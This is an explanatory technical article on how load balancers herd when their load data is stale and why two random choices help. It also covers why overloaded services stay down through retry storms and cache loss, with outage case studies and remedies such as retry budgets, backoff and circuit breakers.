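Load balancers can crowd the same server when their load reports are slightly out of date. They all send new requests to a server that was quiet a moment ago, and it soon has the longest queue. This can happen even though a request inside a data centre reaches its server in a fraction of a millisecond. Drivers who chase a surge, by comparison, need minutes to reach it, and it may be over when they arrive.

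### The appeal of the shortest queue

A single load balancer handling all the traffic can send each request to the server with the fewest unfinished requests. This usually works very well because the load balancer can count the requests going out and the responses coming back, so its data are always current. But large services need many load balancers, and to keep them all current, each server would have to notify every one of them whenever a request arrived or finished. In *LSQ*, Vargaftik, Keslassy and Orda consider that much communication prohibitive. One alternative is to give each load balancer a stored copy of the load data and refresh it from time to time.

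Brooker's *The power of two random choices* describes a cycle in which requests keep going to a previously quiet server long after it has become busy, then go elsewhere once the next refresh shows its long queue, until it is quiet again. This is herding, in which many decision-makers choose the same option because they react alike to the same signal. Load balancers can herd without communicating if they use the same data and the same rule.

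### Nine hundred requests for one server

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models stale load data as a bulletin board that lists the length of every server's queue. In the periodic version, the board updates to the current queue lengths every T service times. In the continuous version, it is always T service times behind. An arriving request goes to a random server, to the least busy of a few servers picked at random, or to the least busy server on the board.

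Suppose there are 100 servers, each receiving an average of 0.9 requests per service time, and the board updates every 10 service times. About 900 requests arrive between updates, and each server can complete about 10 in that time. If one server has the shortest queue on the board, the last rule sends it all 900 requests, which take it about 900 service times to finish. The other 99 servers receive nothing new until the next update.

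Now suppose the load balancer picks two servers at random for each request and sends it to the one with the shorter reported queue. The server with the shortest reported queue gets a request only if it is one of the two, a 2 in 100 chance, so it receives about 18 requests, against an average of 9. Several servers often tie for the shortest queue, so the table also gives the result for a ten-way tie.

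| Rule | Requests sent to the one shortest queue | Requests sent to each of ten tied queues |
|---|---|---|
| Random server | 9 | 9 |
| Better of two | 18 | 17 |
| Best of three | 27 | 25 |
| Best of all 100 | 900 | 90 |

Herding also occurred in a running service. Mitzenmacher cites the developers of TranSend, a 1990s system that ran on a cluster of computers. They at first found "rapid oscillations in queue lengths", which occurred because the system updated its load data periodically.

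### Why two random choices are enough

Comparing only two servers for each request, and ignoring the other 98 reports, prevents herding. Two requests that arrive together almost never have the same pair of servers to choose from, so they rarely compete for the same short queue. Each request still goes to the shorter of its two queues, so the server with the longest queue receives nothing.

Two choices also work surprisingly well when the data are current. Suppose n requests arrive one after another at n empty servers and stay there. If each goes to a random server, the largest number on any server is about

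log n / log log n

If each goes to the least busy of d random servers, the largest number is only about

log log n / log d

plus a constant. Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman, in *The Power of Two Random Choices*, credit this result to Azar, Broder, Karlin and Upfal. Going from one choice to two changes how fast the maximum grows with n, while a third or fourth choice only divides it by a slightly larger constant.

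A request joins a long queue only if both of the servers randomly chosen for it already have long queues. If a tenth of the servers have at least three requests, a new request will draw two of them about one time in a hundred. About a hundredth of the servers will therefore reach four requests, and about one in ten thousand will reach five.

Much the same happens when servers also complete requests. Mitzenmacher (1999), in *On the Analysis of Randomized Load Balancing Schemes*, shows that in a very large system with utilisation λ, the share of servers with at least i requests is λ^i for one random choice and λ^(2^i − 1) for two. At 90% utilisation this gives:

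| Requests at the server | One random choice | Better of two |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 81% | 73% |
| At least 4 | 66% | 21% |
| At least 6 | 53% | 0.1% |

At 90% utilisation, a request spends an average of 10 service times in the system if the load balancer picks one server at random, and 2.6 if it picks two at random and sends the request to the one with the shorter queue. At 99% utilisation, the averages are 100 and 5.4.

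### How old can the data be?

Mitzenmacher simulated the continuous model with 100 servers at 90% utilisation. With two choices, requests spent an average of 3.2 service times in the system when the data were one service time old, 4.9 when they were five old and 6.7 when they were ten old. Choosing a server at random, which doesn't use the data, gives a longer average of 10 service times.

The best rule depends on how quickly the load data go out of date. *Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) compares rules for choosing among 100 servers under one of Mitzenmacher's periodic workloads. When the interval between load reports is less than a tenth of a service time, picking the server with the lowest reported load beats picking the less loaded of two random servers by more than 70%. At longer intervals, the two-server rule quickly becomes much better. It also beats picking one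 server at random until the interval reaches about 36 service times. At 100 service times, random choice is twice as good as the two-server rule.

Stale data does more harm when a load balancer compares more servers, because more requests then go to the one that appears best. Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026), in *Balanced allocation*, simulated 1,000 servers at 95% utilisation. The table gives the average number of requests at a server, with the age of the data converted into service times.

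| Servers compared | Current data | 1 to 2 service times old | 5 to 6 service times old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

The small differences in the first row are due to chance. With four choices and the oldest data, individual queues repeatedly filled quickly and then drained slowly until they were nearly empty. An operator who can't keep load data fresh should therefore compare fewer servers.

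Varying the age of the data from one request to the next also reduces herding. When Mitzenmacher gave each request data of a random age, keeping the average age the same, every rule that used the data did much better, even the rule of choosing the apparently least loaded of all 100 servers. Requests that arrived together were now assigned using different data, so they went to different servers, and some of the data were almost current.

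A load balancer can also correct old data for what has probably happened since. TranSend's developers fixed their oscillations by adding each new request to the recorded load of its server without waiting for the next report. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, this approach did substantially better than picking the less loaded of two random servers when reports were infrequent, but it requires a central record that every request can update. Dahlin's method uses the age of the report and the arrival rate to calculate what share of requests each server should get, so that the queues even out by the time the next report arrives. It beat existing methods by up to 60% in simulations with moderately old data, but it can do badly if the estimate of the arrival rate is wrong.

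These remedies assume that all clients follow the same rule. Mitzenmacher also simulated selfish requests that went to the best server on the whole board while the rest compared two servers. When 1% were selfish and the data were one service time old, the selfish requests took 2.2 service times and the others 3.2. When 25% were selfish and the data were ten service times old, the selfish requests took 10.9 and the others 8.2. The average for everyone rose from 6.7 to 8.9. Clients therefore have a reason to start being selfish when the data are fresh and few others are doing it.

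### When traffic swung across the ARPANET

Engineers can't always break up a herd by making choices random. On the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, each switching node chose the next link for every packet separately. The nodes had to agree on routes, because otherwise a packet could travel in a loop. From 1979, every node used the same list of link delays, each averaged over ten seconds, to calculate the routes with the least total delay.

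This worked under light traffic, when a link's delay hardly depended on how many packets used it. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) illustrates the problem under heavy traffic with two regions joined by two identical links, A and B. If most of the traffic happens to use A, its measured delay rises. All the nodes recalculate their routes at nearly the same time and move the traffic to B. The next measurement shows a long delay on B, so the nodes move the traffic back. Half the capacity between the regions is idle at any moment, and the swings continue until traffic subsides.

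The old cost measure allowed a busy link to appear 20 times as expensive as an identical quiet one, which could drive away all of its traffic. Khanna and Zinky left the route calculation alone and damped the cost measure in July 1987:

- The cost of a standard ground link stayed constant until the link was half full, and could then rise to at most three times its idle level.
- Each report averaged new measurements with earlier ones, and could change the cost by only a little more than half its idle level.
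- A link that came back into service started at its maximum cost, so that traffic returned gradually.

These changes lowered the gain of the feedback loop. Khanna and Zinky calculated what would happen to an average link that would be 75% full if its cost were the same as the other links'. The old measure would quadruple the link's cost and drive away over 90% of its traffic, while the new one would double the cost and drive away less than 30%. Traffic could still oscillate, but the swings were too small to empty a link.

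Between May and August 1987, the average round-trip time at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic rose by 13%. Part of the improvement came from a change in the traffic, since the shortest possible paths between its sources and destinations were 18% shorter in August. But packet losses from congestion also dropped sharply just after the damping was introduced, which is better evidence that it worked.

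### Bursts, priorities and wrong reports

Demand on a large service can temporarily exceed its capacity, for instance after breaking news. Diwan and colleagues simulated bursts that raised arrivals to 114% of capacity. They measured the queues after each burst, allowing enough time for a perfectly balanced system to recover. With random assignment, the average queue was 32 requests in runs with four bursts and 19 in runs without any. With two choices, it was about 3.2 in both cases.

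Random assignment recovers slowly because it spreads the backlog unevenly. If a burst leaves an average of m extra requests per server, many servers have about √m more than the average and are still busy after others have finished. With two choices, the longest queue is only slightly above the average, so nearly all the servers finish at about the same time. The simulated clients did not resend slow requests, so these results don't apply to retry storms.

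In another simulation, requests fell into three classes of urgency, and servers always handled the most urgent first. Giving each request two choices of server instead of one cut the average number of low-priority requests at a server from about 17 to between 2.1 and 2.5. The most urgent requests gained little because they hardly waited even with random assignment. Comparing only the number of requests in the same class worked about as well as using more information, which makes priorities easy to add to an existing load balancer.

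Load reports can also be wrong. *The Power of Two Choices with Load Comparison Errors* (Bhambay, Mukhopadhyay and Vasantam, 2023) shows that if the load balancer confuses only queues of similar length, as it might with slightly old data, two choices remain far better than random assignment in a large, heavily loaded system. This is true even if it always gets the close comparisons wrong, because avoiding very long queues matters most under heavy load. At light load, frequent errors of this kind can make two choices worse than random assignment.

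Errors that occur however different the queues are can do more damage. An attacker could cause them by falsifying load reports. Let ε be the probability that a request goes to the busier of its two servers. The server with the longest queue is one of the two for 2 in every n requests and receives a share ε of those. With n servers and nλ requests per service time, it therefore receives 2ελ requests per service time, and its queue keeps growing if this exceeds 1. The system is stable only if

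λ < 1 / (2ε)

At ε = 0.8, two choices is stable only up to 62.5% of capacity, while random assignment is stable up to 100%. If ε is at most 0.5, two choices is also stable up to 100%.

The evidence on bursts, priorities and errors comes from simulations and proofs. Diwan and colleagues drew on experience with Google's services to choose what to study, but they report no measurements from those services.

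### Unequal servers

Picking two servers at random and sending the request to the one with the shorter queue can fail badly when some servers are much faster than others. Suppose 10 of 100 servers can each complete 20 requests per second and the other 90 can complete one each, for a total capacity of 290. Both picks are slow servers 81% of the time, and those requests go to a slow server even if the fast ones are idle. Above 111 requests per second, which is only 38% of total capacity, the slow servers receive more requests than they can complete and their queues grow without limit.

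Vargaftik and colleagues propose a different rule for such systems, in which each load balancer keeps its own record of all the queues, which may be out of date, and sends requests to the shortest queue in that record. The records differ, so the load balancers don't all choose the same server. The queues remain stable even with unequal servers, as long as the average error in the records stays within some limit.

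In simulations, this rule often did better than giving every load balancer exact, current data. Even with current data, load balancers herd if many act at the same moment, because they all find the same shortest queue. But in the model they all act in the same time slot, so it may overstate the rule's advantage.

The two-choices method is nevertheless common in practice. Vargaftik and colleagues report that NGINX and HAProxy, two widely used load balancers, have added it. They quote NGINX's head of products, who recommends it for groups of independent load balancers but considers it less effective than choosing the shortest queue when there is only one load balancer. Some services still assign work without any load data. According to Diwan and colleagues, Gmail and Amazon's Dynamo database use consistent hashing, which assigns users or transactions to servers by a fixed calculation and affects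 load in much the same way as choosing at random.

### Balancing without processor load

Queue length is only one measure of how busy a server is. Google's standard method, weighted round robin, instead gives each server a share of requests that evens out processor use. *Load is not what you should balance* (Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can backfire on machines that also run other programs.

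In one example, a service runs on 100 machines and is guaranteed 40% of the processor on each. Other programs use the remaining 60% on two of the machines, while the other 98 have spare capacity. If demand briefly rises 10% above the service's total guarantee, balancing the load equally means the service needs 44% of the processor on every machine. The 98 machines can provide this, but on the two full ones the system slows the service down to protect the other programs. About 2% of all requests could then be slow, though only about 0.2% of the work exceeded the capacity available on the machines it was sent to.

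Processor use is also always a stale signal, because it has to be averaged over some period. One-minute averages for YouTube's homepage service stayed within the limit on every machine, but one-second averages at busy times often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than twice the limit.

Google's newer load balancer, Prequal, chooses a server based on how many requests each one is handling and how quickly it has recently responded. Prequal regularly polls a few random servers for both figures and keeps up to 16 recent replies. It excludes servers handling unusually many requests, then picks the one with the fastest responses from the rest. If all are handling unusually many, it picks the one with the fewest. Different copies of Prequal have replies from different random servers, so they are unlikely to crowd the same one. After sending a request, Prequal adds it to the stored count for that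 server, much as TranSend did.

When part of YouTube's homepage traffic switched from weighted round robin to Prequal, the slowest responses became 40 to 50% faster. The number of requests in progress on the busiest servers fell from about 225 to 50, and errors due to imbalance almost disappeared. In a separate test with 100 servers, Google raised the load to 174% of the service's guaranteed processor time. More than a quarter of requests failed under weighted round robin, and none under Prequal. Prequal could handle that load only because other programs had left enough of the machines' capacity unused.

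The YouTube comparison doesn't show how well ordinary two-choice balancing would have done. In the tests, a version that received load reports every half second had longer delays than Prequal. A typical request took around 80 milliseconds, so a report could be about six times that old. Another formula for combining the two signals came within 3 to 8% of Prequal when it polled servers at random in the same way, which suggests that fresh, random samples matter more than the exact formula.

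Keeping load information fresh requires extra messages. On YouTube, Prequal checked the load of five servers for every request, which made the total number of messages six times as high. Google found the extra work negligible compared with the work of answering each request, but it could matter for a service with very small requests. In the tests, Prequal's performance dropped markedly when it made fewer than one check per request.

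A load balancer can send traffic to the wrong server even when its load figures are current. A misconfigured server may reject many requests immediately, so it has few in progress and its processor is nearly idle. The load balancer therefore sends it more requests, and it rejects many of those too. Wydrowski and colleagues call this sinkholing. Newer load reports don't help because the server does have spare capacity, so the load balancer also has to take errors into account. Weighted round robin includes error rates in its calculation, and Prequal has separate rules to prevent sinkholing.

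## Why do overloaded computer services stay down after the cause is gone?

Even perfect load balancing can't help if the servers together have more work than they can do. Such an overload usually ends when demand falls or engineers repair the fault that caused it. In a metastable failure, it continues even then, sometimes for hours, because the overload itself creates extra work or wastes capacity.

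*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a framework for these failures, with examples from Facebook. A service in a vulnerable state copes with its normal load but may not recover from a temporary overload. A trigger, such as a burst of requests or a faulty update, overloads the service, and a feedback loop called a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has ended. Brooker calls the result "down but up" because the servers are running but almost no request succeeds.

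Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider this definition too narrow because some of these failures don't look like overloads. In an incident on a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

### Why operators accept the risk

A service is safe if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload by itself, but keeping the load that low is expensive. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which keeps copies of popular data in fast memory, answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second with the same database. The operator would need a database ten times as large to be safe without the cache.

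*It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) argues that avoiding the vulnerable state is impossible for some systems and wasteful for others. Operators also can't easily tell how much risk they are taking. Huang and colleagues write that operators of large systems make a best guess about how close to the limit to run.

### How a retry storm keeps going

A retry storm is an overload sustained by clients that time out (stop waiting for an answer) and resend their requests. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second is receiving 700 when other work on the same machines temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Waits lengthen until clients time out and resend their requests, which doubles the load to 1,400.

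| Stage | Capacity per second | Requests per second | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 700 | none |
| Capacity dips | 600 | 700 | grows by 100 a second |
| Clients resend | 600 | 1,400 | grows by 800 a second |
| Capacity returns | 1,000 | 1,400 | grows by 400 a second |

Without resends, the service would have had room for 300 extra requests a second once its capacity returned, and would soon have cleared the backlog. Instead the backlog keeps growing, so clients keep timing out and resending. If the server handles the oldest requests first, much of its work is also useless, because the senders have already given up.

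The retry storm takes time to start. If clients time out after two seconds, retries begin only when the backlog reaches 1,200 requests, which is two seconds of work at the reduced capacity. The backlog grows by 100 requests a second during the dip, so this takes 12 seconds. A shorter dip would cause no retries and no lasting damage.

Once the storm is under way, returning to normal demand isn't enough to end it. Huang and colleagues prove that a service always recovers if

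normal load < normal capacity / largest possible amplification

where amplification is the factor by which the sustaining effects multiply the load or reduce the capacity. Here each request can arrive twice, so the service is safe only below 500 requests a second. At 700 it seemed to have plenty of slack, but it was already vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues also produced retry storms in a real database, MongoDB, running on three servers. Clients timed out after three seconds and retried up to four times. They triggered the storms by temporarily cutting the main server's processor capacity.

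| Cut in capacity | Duration | Normal load per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 | stayed down |
| 80% | 10 s | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that stayed down, clients sent about 20,000 requests a second, three times the normal number, but only about 600 succeeded. The database hadn't recovered when the 500-second test ended. Only one run was reported per setting, so the exact boundary between recovery and a lasting outage is uncertain, but a one-second difference in the fault's duration can evidently determine whether the outage lasts. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools for finding such boundaries in advance.

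### When a cache empties

A service can also stay down without any retries. Suppose the cache in the earlier example loses its contents. All 3,000 requests a second then go to a database that can handle 300. Even if the cache still answered 80% of requests, down from 90%, the database's load would double to 600 requests a second.

The application refills the cache by storing a copy of each answer it gets from the database. The overloaded database answers so slowly that the application times out first and has nothing to store. The cache therefore stays nearly empty, which keeps the database overloaded.

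Huang and colleagues reproduced this with a web application, a database of 34.6 million entries and a much smaller cache. They deleted the most popular items from the cache and counted the failure as metastable if the service hadn't recovered within an hour. The service recovered even from a complete wipe at low request rates, but at higher rates smaller losses kept it down. Raising the timeout from one second to two made the service less vulnerable, because more answers arrived in time to refill the cache. However, clients also take longer to notice a real failure when the timeout is longer.

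They found another loop in a running service at Twitter. It involved garbage collection, in which a program frees memory it no longer needs. During a test at peak load, requests piled up and occupied memory. Garbage collection then took more processor time, which slowed the requests and made more of them pile up. Operators reduced the load in several steps. At one point the load was more than 20% lower than before the trouble began, yet the queue was over 50% longer and the share of successful requests was still falling. The service recovered only after a restart.

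### How common are these failures?

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports from cloud companies and smaller organisations. They identified 21 metastable failures and also studied the Twitter case. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. Engineers' errors, such as faulty updates, were a trigger in about 45%, and surges in load were a trigger in about 35%. Many had more than one trigger. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

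AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published summaries of 15 major outages from April 2011 to December 2021, the decade before the survey, and at least 4 of them fit the pattern. This share is more informative than 21 out of 600, because AWS promises to publish a summary of every event with broad and significant impact, while the other reports came from many sources with different standards. It still depends on judgement, since incident reports often leave out details, and Huang and colleagues marked several of their 21 cases as only plausible.

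Engineers who mistake the trigger for the whole cause can make the next failure worse. In 2014, storage servers for Amazon's SimpleDB database overloaded the system that tracked which of them were active. After several failed retries, the servers stopped serving data. Engineers concluded that the servers should have kept retrying, and made them do so. About a year later, a similar failure hit another Amazon database, DynamoDB, whose storage servers kept retrying and greatly increased the load. Spotify engineers added detailed logging after one retry storm to help them understand it. During the next one, the logging made every retry take more work.

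### Google Cloud, June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, describes an outage that began at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June 2025. A policy update with blank fields triggered the outage, reaching every region within seconds and crashing Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota.

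Engineers identified the fault within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Smaller regions then began to recover. In large ones such as us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google called this a "herd effect" and blamed it on the lack of randomised exponential backoff, which would have made each copy wait a different and increasing time between retries. Engineers limited how many copies could start at once and sent some traffic to other databases. Recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m.

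The overload in us-central1 clearly outlasted the crash that triggered it, but it is less certain that the overload sustained itself. If copies that couldn't read the database kept retrying, there was a loop. Google's remark about backoff suggests that they did, but its account doesn't describe any retries.

### AWS, October 2025

The loop is much clearer in the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, when a timing error in the software that maintains DynamoDB's internet addresses deleted the database's address for the whole Northern Virginia region. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach the database again by 2:40.

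By then EC2, which rents out virtual machines, was also in trouble. Its manager program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. A server without a lease can't accept new virtual machines. Leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours, so the manager now had to re-establish a very large number of them. According to AWS, this took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout put another attempt in the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse".

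At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. Restarting them emptied their queues, and all the leases were back by 5:28. The self-sustaining overload therefore accounts for at most three of the nearly twelve hours between the database's recovery and the end of the outage.

Clearing a backlog of network settings for new virtual machines took much of the remaining time, until 10:36 a.m. That delay may have started a second loop. Some machines went into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed them. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, delaying its checks and causing it to take more capacity out of service. Engineers ended this by switching off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity the checks can remove and to slow incoming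 work when queues grow long.

### Two outages in 2026 without a clear loop

Retries can rise sharply without causing a metastable failure. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables unexpectedly cut network capacity between data centres in Oregon, and automatic rerouting failed. Requests slowed and clients sent more retries. Most services recovered once engineers restored the network, 2 hours 22 minutes after the outage began, though some still had backlogs to clear. Engineers had also moved traffic away from the damaged network, so we can't tell whether the retries would have kept the services down without that step.

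One of Google's three London zones lost power on 20 October 2026. Work moved to the other two and saturated them, but Google Cloud describes no self-sustaining overload in this outage. Restoring service for most customers took about six hours, largely because engineers had to check the storage devices before letting customers back in. The last few databases took about twelve hours to recover.

### Limiting retries

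Capping the number of retries limits how far a retry storm can multiply the load. A retry budget instead caps retries as a share of traffic, for example at 10% of first attempts. Nearly every failed request can still be retried when failures are rare, but the budget soon runs out when most requests fail.

The following table applies the recovery condition of Huang and colleagues, assuming that retries are the only sustaining effect.

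| Rule | Most requests sent per original request | Always recovers below |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited retries | no limit | no safe load |
| Up to 3 retries | 4 | 25% of capacity |
| Up to 2 retries | 3 | 33% |
| 1 retry | 2 | 50% |
| Budget of 10% | 1.1 | 91% |

Limits on individual clients are much weaker when a request passes through several services in turn and each one retries. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, calculate that if a share p of attempts fails and each service retries up to three times, one layer multiplies the load by

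1 + p + p² + p³

A service that tries each request up to four times makes an average of 1.875 attempts per request if half the attempts fail. Three layers of such services can multiply the load by up to 6.6, or by up to 64 if every attempt fails. In one set of simulations, the load rose by at most 34%, mainly because full queues rejected the excess.

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the effect of retries on vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server. Requests arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 270%. Clients waited 120 seconds for an answer and then retried up to three times. Without retries, service recovered 8 to 9 minutes after the burst. With retries, no request sent in the 12 minutes after the burst got an answer. At four attempts per request, the normal 60% load became 240% of capacity, which was enough to keep the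 server overloaded.

Cancelling work as soon as the client gives up didn't restore service in any run, and only 12 to 38% of the requests made after the burst got an answer. A retry typically waited in the queue until less than half a second before its 120-second deadline. The server started it and then cancelled it, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Of the server's processing of prompts, the text that users send, 79 to 85% went to work it later cancelled.

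A 10% retry budget restored service, but many requests from the burst never got an answer. When each retry was instead attached to the work already under way for the same request, every request from the burst onward got an answer, though some were late. This method failed if the server cancelled work immediately, because retries then had nothing to attach to. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling fixed this. With cancellation in use, however, the server answered more of the later requests on time under the retry budget, so the better choice depends on whether late answers are still useful. Zhang and Wang favour attaching retries for AI agents that need every answer to finish a task.

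Their tests used artificial traffic on a single processor at a time, but they ran working software. *RetryGuard* (2025) tested a controller that adjusts retries separately at each service in a small sample application. The controller prevented a retry storm and cut the peak number of server copies by almost two thirds. This also saved money, because automatic scaling had been adding servers to handle the retries.

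### Waiting longer between retries

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt, for instance 100, 200 and then 400 milliseconds. Adding random jitter to these waits keeps clients that failed together from retrying at the same time. The waits give an overloaded service time to clear its queue, and clients stop retrying once they succeed. In the model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, where normal demand was below capacity, switching to exponential backoff prevented the retry storm.

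Backoff can't end the overload if demand stays above capacity. If users send 1,200 new requests a second to a service that can handle 1,000, the queue never clears, however long clients wait before retrying. Failed requests still come back later and add to the new ones.

The closest test is Mehan and Saluja's simulation of five services in a chain, each normally running at half its capacity. In one scenario, three services failed 60% of their requests. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With three retries, exponential backoff and jitter, only 41.5% did, because the retries took queue places that new requests could have used. The waits added up to less than a second, so the results don't show what waits of a minute would do. The simulation set the failure rates directly, so it measured harm during a fault, not whether services stayed down afterwards.

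Many programmers don't use even this basic protection. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry settings in 23 open-source Python projects. Only one randomised its wait, and 31% retried with no wait. A few projects supplied many of the settings, so the percentages may not hold for software in general.

### Load shedding

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the rest can succeed. Operators used it in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues surveyed. It works by reducing the load until the service can recover, which can require a load far below normal capacity. In the worked example of a retry storm, operators would have to refuse more than 200 of the 700 new requests each second, even though the service could normally handle all 700.

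Huang and colleagues say these outages last so long partly because operators who don't understand the loop can't tell how many requests to refuse. Refusing new requests may also leave the harmful backlog in place, as happened at Twitter. A limit on queue length avoids this by refusing requests before they start to wait. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a small limit on the server's queue restored service even though clients retried refused requests.

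Adding servers raises the safe load without rejecting requests. But losing a cache that answers 99% of requests multiplies the database's load by 100, and few operators could add that much capacity in time.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a client-side rule that stops all requests to a failing service for a set time. This prevents retries and so breaks the loop completely, but it also blocks requests that would have succeeded.

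Mehan and Saluja simulated a circuit breaker that cut off a service for 30 seconds once half its requests had failed. It held the extra load from retries to 3% or less. When a slowdown spread across two of the five services, 65.4% of requests succeeded without retries and 55.1% with ordinary retries. The success rate was 63.7% with the circuit breaker and 64.4% with an adaptive retry budget, which shrank as failures increased or when a service signalled that it was overloaded. Both methods removed most of the harm from retries, but neither did better than having no retries.

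### Serving the newest request first

Most queues serve the oldest request first. During an overload, every request can then reach the server just as its sender gives up. Serving the newest first lets at least some clients get an answer in time, so they don't retry. In the worked example, only 700 of the 1,400 requests a second are new, so the server could answer all of those promptly and the retries would stop. But people whose requests are already old may never get an answer.

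Zhang and Wang found that serving the newest requests first restored service, but they also limited the number of requests in progress and used cancellation, so the effect of the order alone is unknown. Farahbakhsh and colleagues similarly recommend keeping retries in a separate queue and serving original requests first. They argue that this can prevent a retry storm without the delays that backoff adds. The server must be able to recognise which requests are retries.

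### Restarting in stages

Restarting a server throws away its queue, including work that nobody is waiting for any more. This can end the loop at once, as it did for the EC2 manager. But a restart also creates load, because programs have to reconnect and reload their data, and a restarted cache is empty. If everything restarts together, that load can cause a new overload, as happened at Google in June 2025.

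Engineers therefore restart a few machines at a time and let traffic back gradually. In London, Google readmitted traffic in steps only after it had restored enough of the storage system. The evidence for this approach comes from incident reports, not controlled tests. Gradual recovery prolongs the outage for the customers who have to wait, and it takes preparation. AWS had no established procedure for recovering the EC2 manager, so its engineers tried several other measures first and began the restarts almost two hours after the database had come back.

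## Can an operator tell in advance that a system is close to collapse?

Response times, error rates and utilisation show how a service copes with current demand, but not what would happen after a shock. A service that a short fault could push into metastable failure can therefore look healthy and efficient. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on an industrial service. One server passes requests to a second, which can handle 2.8 a second but normally receives 0.5, so it is busy only 18% of the time.

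However, up to 32 requests can be waiting at the second server at once. The server needs more than 11 seconds to process that many, but clients time out after 5 seconds and resend each request up to five times, which can raise the load to 3 requests a second. The model's mixing time, a rough proxy for recovery time, was about 10 million seconds, or almost four months.

Counting retries gives little advance warning. According to *RetryGuard*, the retry rate rises sharply only as load reaches capacity, when the overload is already starting. Ride-hailing platforms, however, can watch the ratio of idle drivers to drivers heading for a pickup and calculate its danger level from travel times.

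### How large a shock can the service survive?

Whether a service recovers from a shock without help depends on how deep the shock is, how long it lasts and how busy the service was beforehand. Huang and colleagues tested this on a small program that slowed down when its memory filled up, pausing it for different lengths of time at different request rates. At high rates, even short pauses led to a lasting failure. Giving the program more memory let it survive longer pauses.

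To see why duration matters, suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. Clients give up on a request after 5 seconds and resend it once. The server handles requests in order of arrival, including those that clients have given up on. A fault then cuts its capacity to 50 requests a second, so the backlog grows by 30 a second.

If the fault lasts 10 seconds, the backlog reaches 300 requests. No request waits more than 3.75 seconds, so no client resends. When capacity returns, the server can handle 20 more requests a second than it receives, so it clears the backlog in 15 seconds.

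If the fault lasts 60 seconds, the first clients time out after 13.3 seconds, when the backlog is 400 requests. Requests then arrive at 160 a second and the backlog grows by 110 a second, reaching about 5,500 by the end of the fault. Capacity then returns to 100 requests a second, but a new request has 55 seconds of work ahead of it, so its client also times out and resends. The backlog keeps growing, now by 60 requests a second.

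This service can survive a fault of up to about 14 seconds. The recovery condition of Huang and colleagues can also be applied to the amplification reached during the shock, which here must stay below 100/80, or 1.25. The amplification is 1 in the 10-second fault, because nobody resends, and 2 in the 60-second fault.

The next table repeats the calculation for other loads. The normal response times come from the simple queue with random arrivals.

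| Requests per second | Normal response time | Recovery after a 10-second fault | Longest fault without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.03 s | 2.5 s | 30 s |
| 80 | 0.05 s | 15 s | 13.3 s |
| 90 | 0.1 s | 40 s | 11.3 s |
| 95 | 0.2 s | 90 s | 10.6 s |

The normal response times are all far below the 5-second timeout, so none of them would worry an operator. The recovery times differ much more, so they are a useful measure, and an operator can collect them from the small faults that happen anyway. But an operator can't tell from them the longest fault the service can survive. If clients never resent requests, the service would take just as long to recover from a 10-second fault, but it would also survive the 60-second one.

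### Combining models, simulation and emulation

Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, look for these limits with a series of methods that become more realistic but need more resources. The first is a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states and gives the probability of moving from one state to another. Here, each state is defined by the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried.

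| Method | What it contains | What it predicts | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model | Average rates of arrival, service and retrying | Which states lead to a lasting overload, and the average recovery time | Seconds |
| Simulation | Individual requests, queues and timers | The course of a particular shock | Minutes |
| Emulation | A dummy service on real cloud equipment | Whether real networks and processors change the result | Hours |
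| Stress test | The real service | Whether it fails under the chosen conditions | Hours or more |

In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after 5 seconds and retry up to five times, and the queue holds up to 150 requests. In the Markov model, the tipping point was about 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 more waiting to be retried. Beyond that point, both numbers would probably keep growing.

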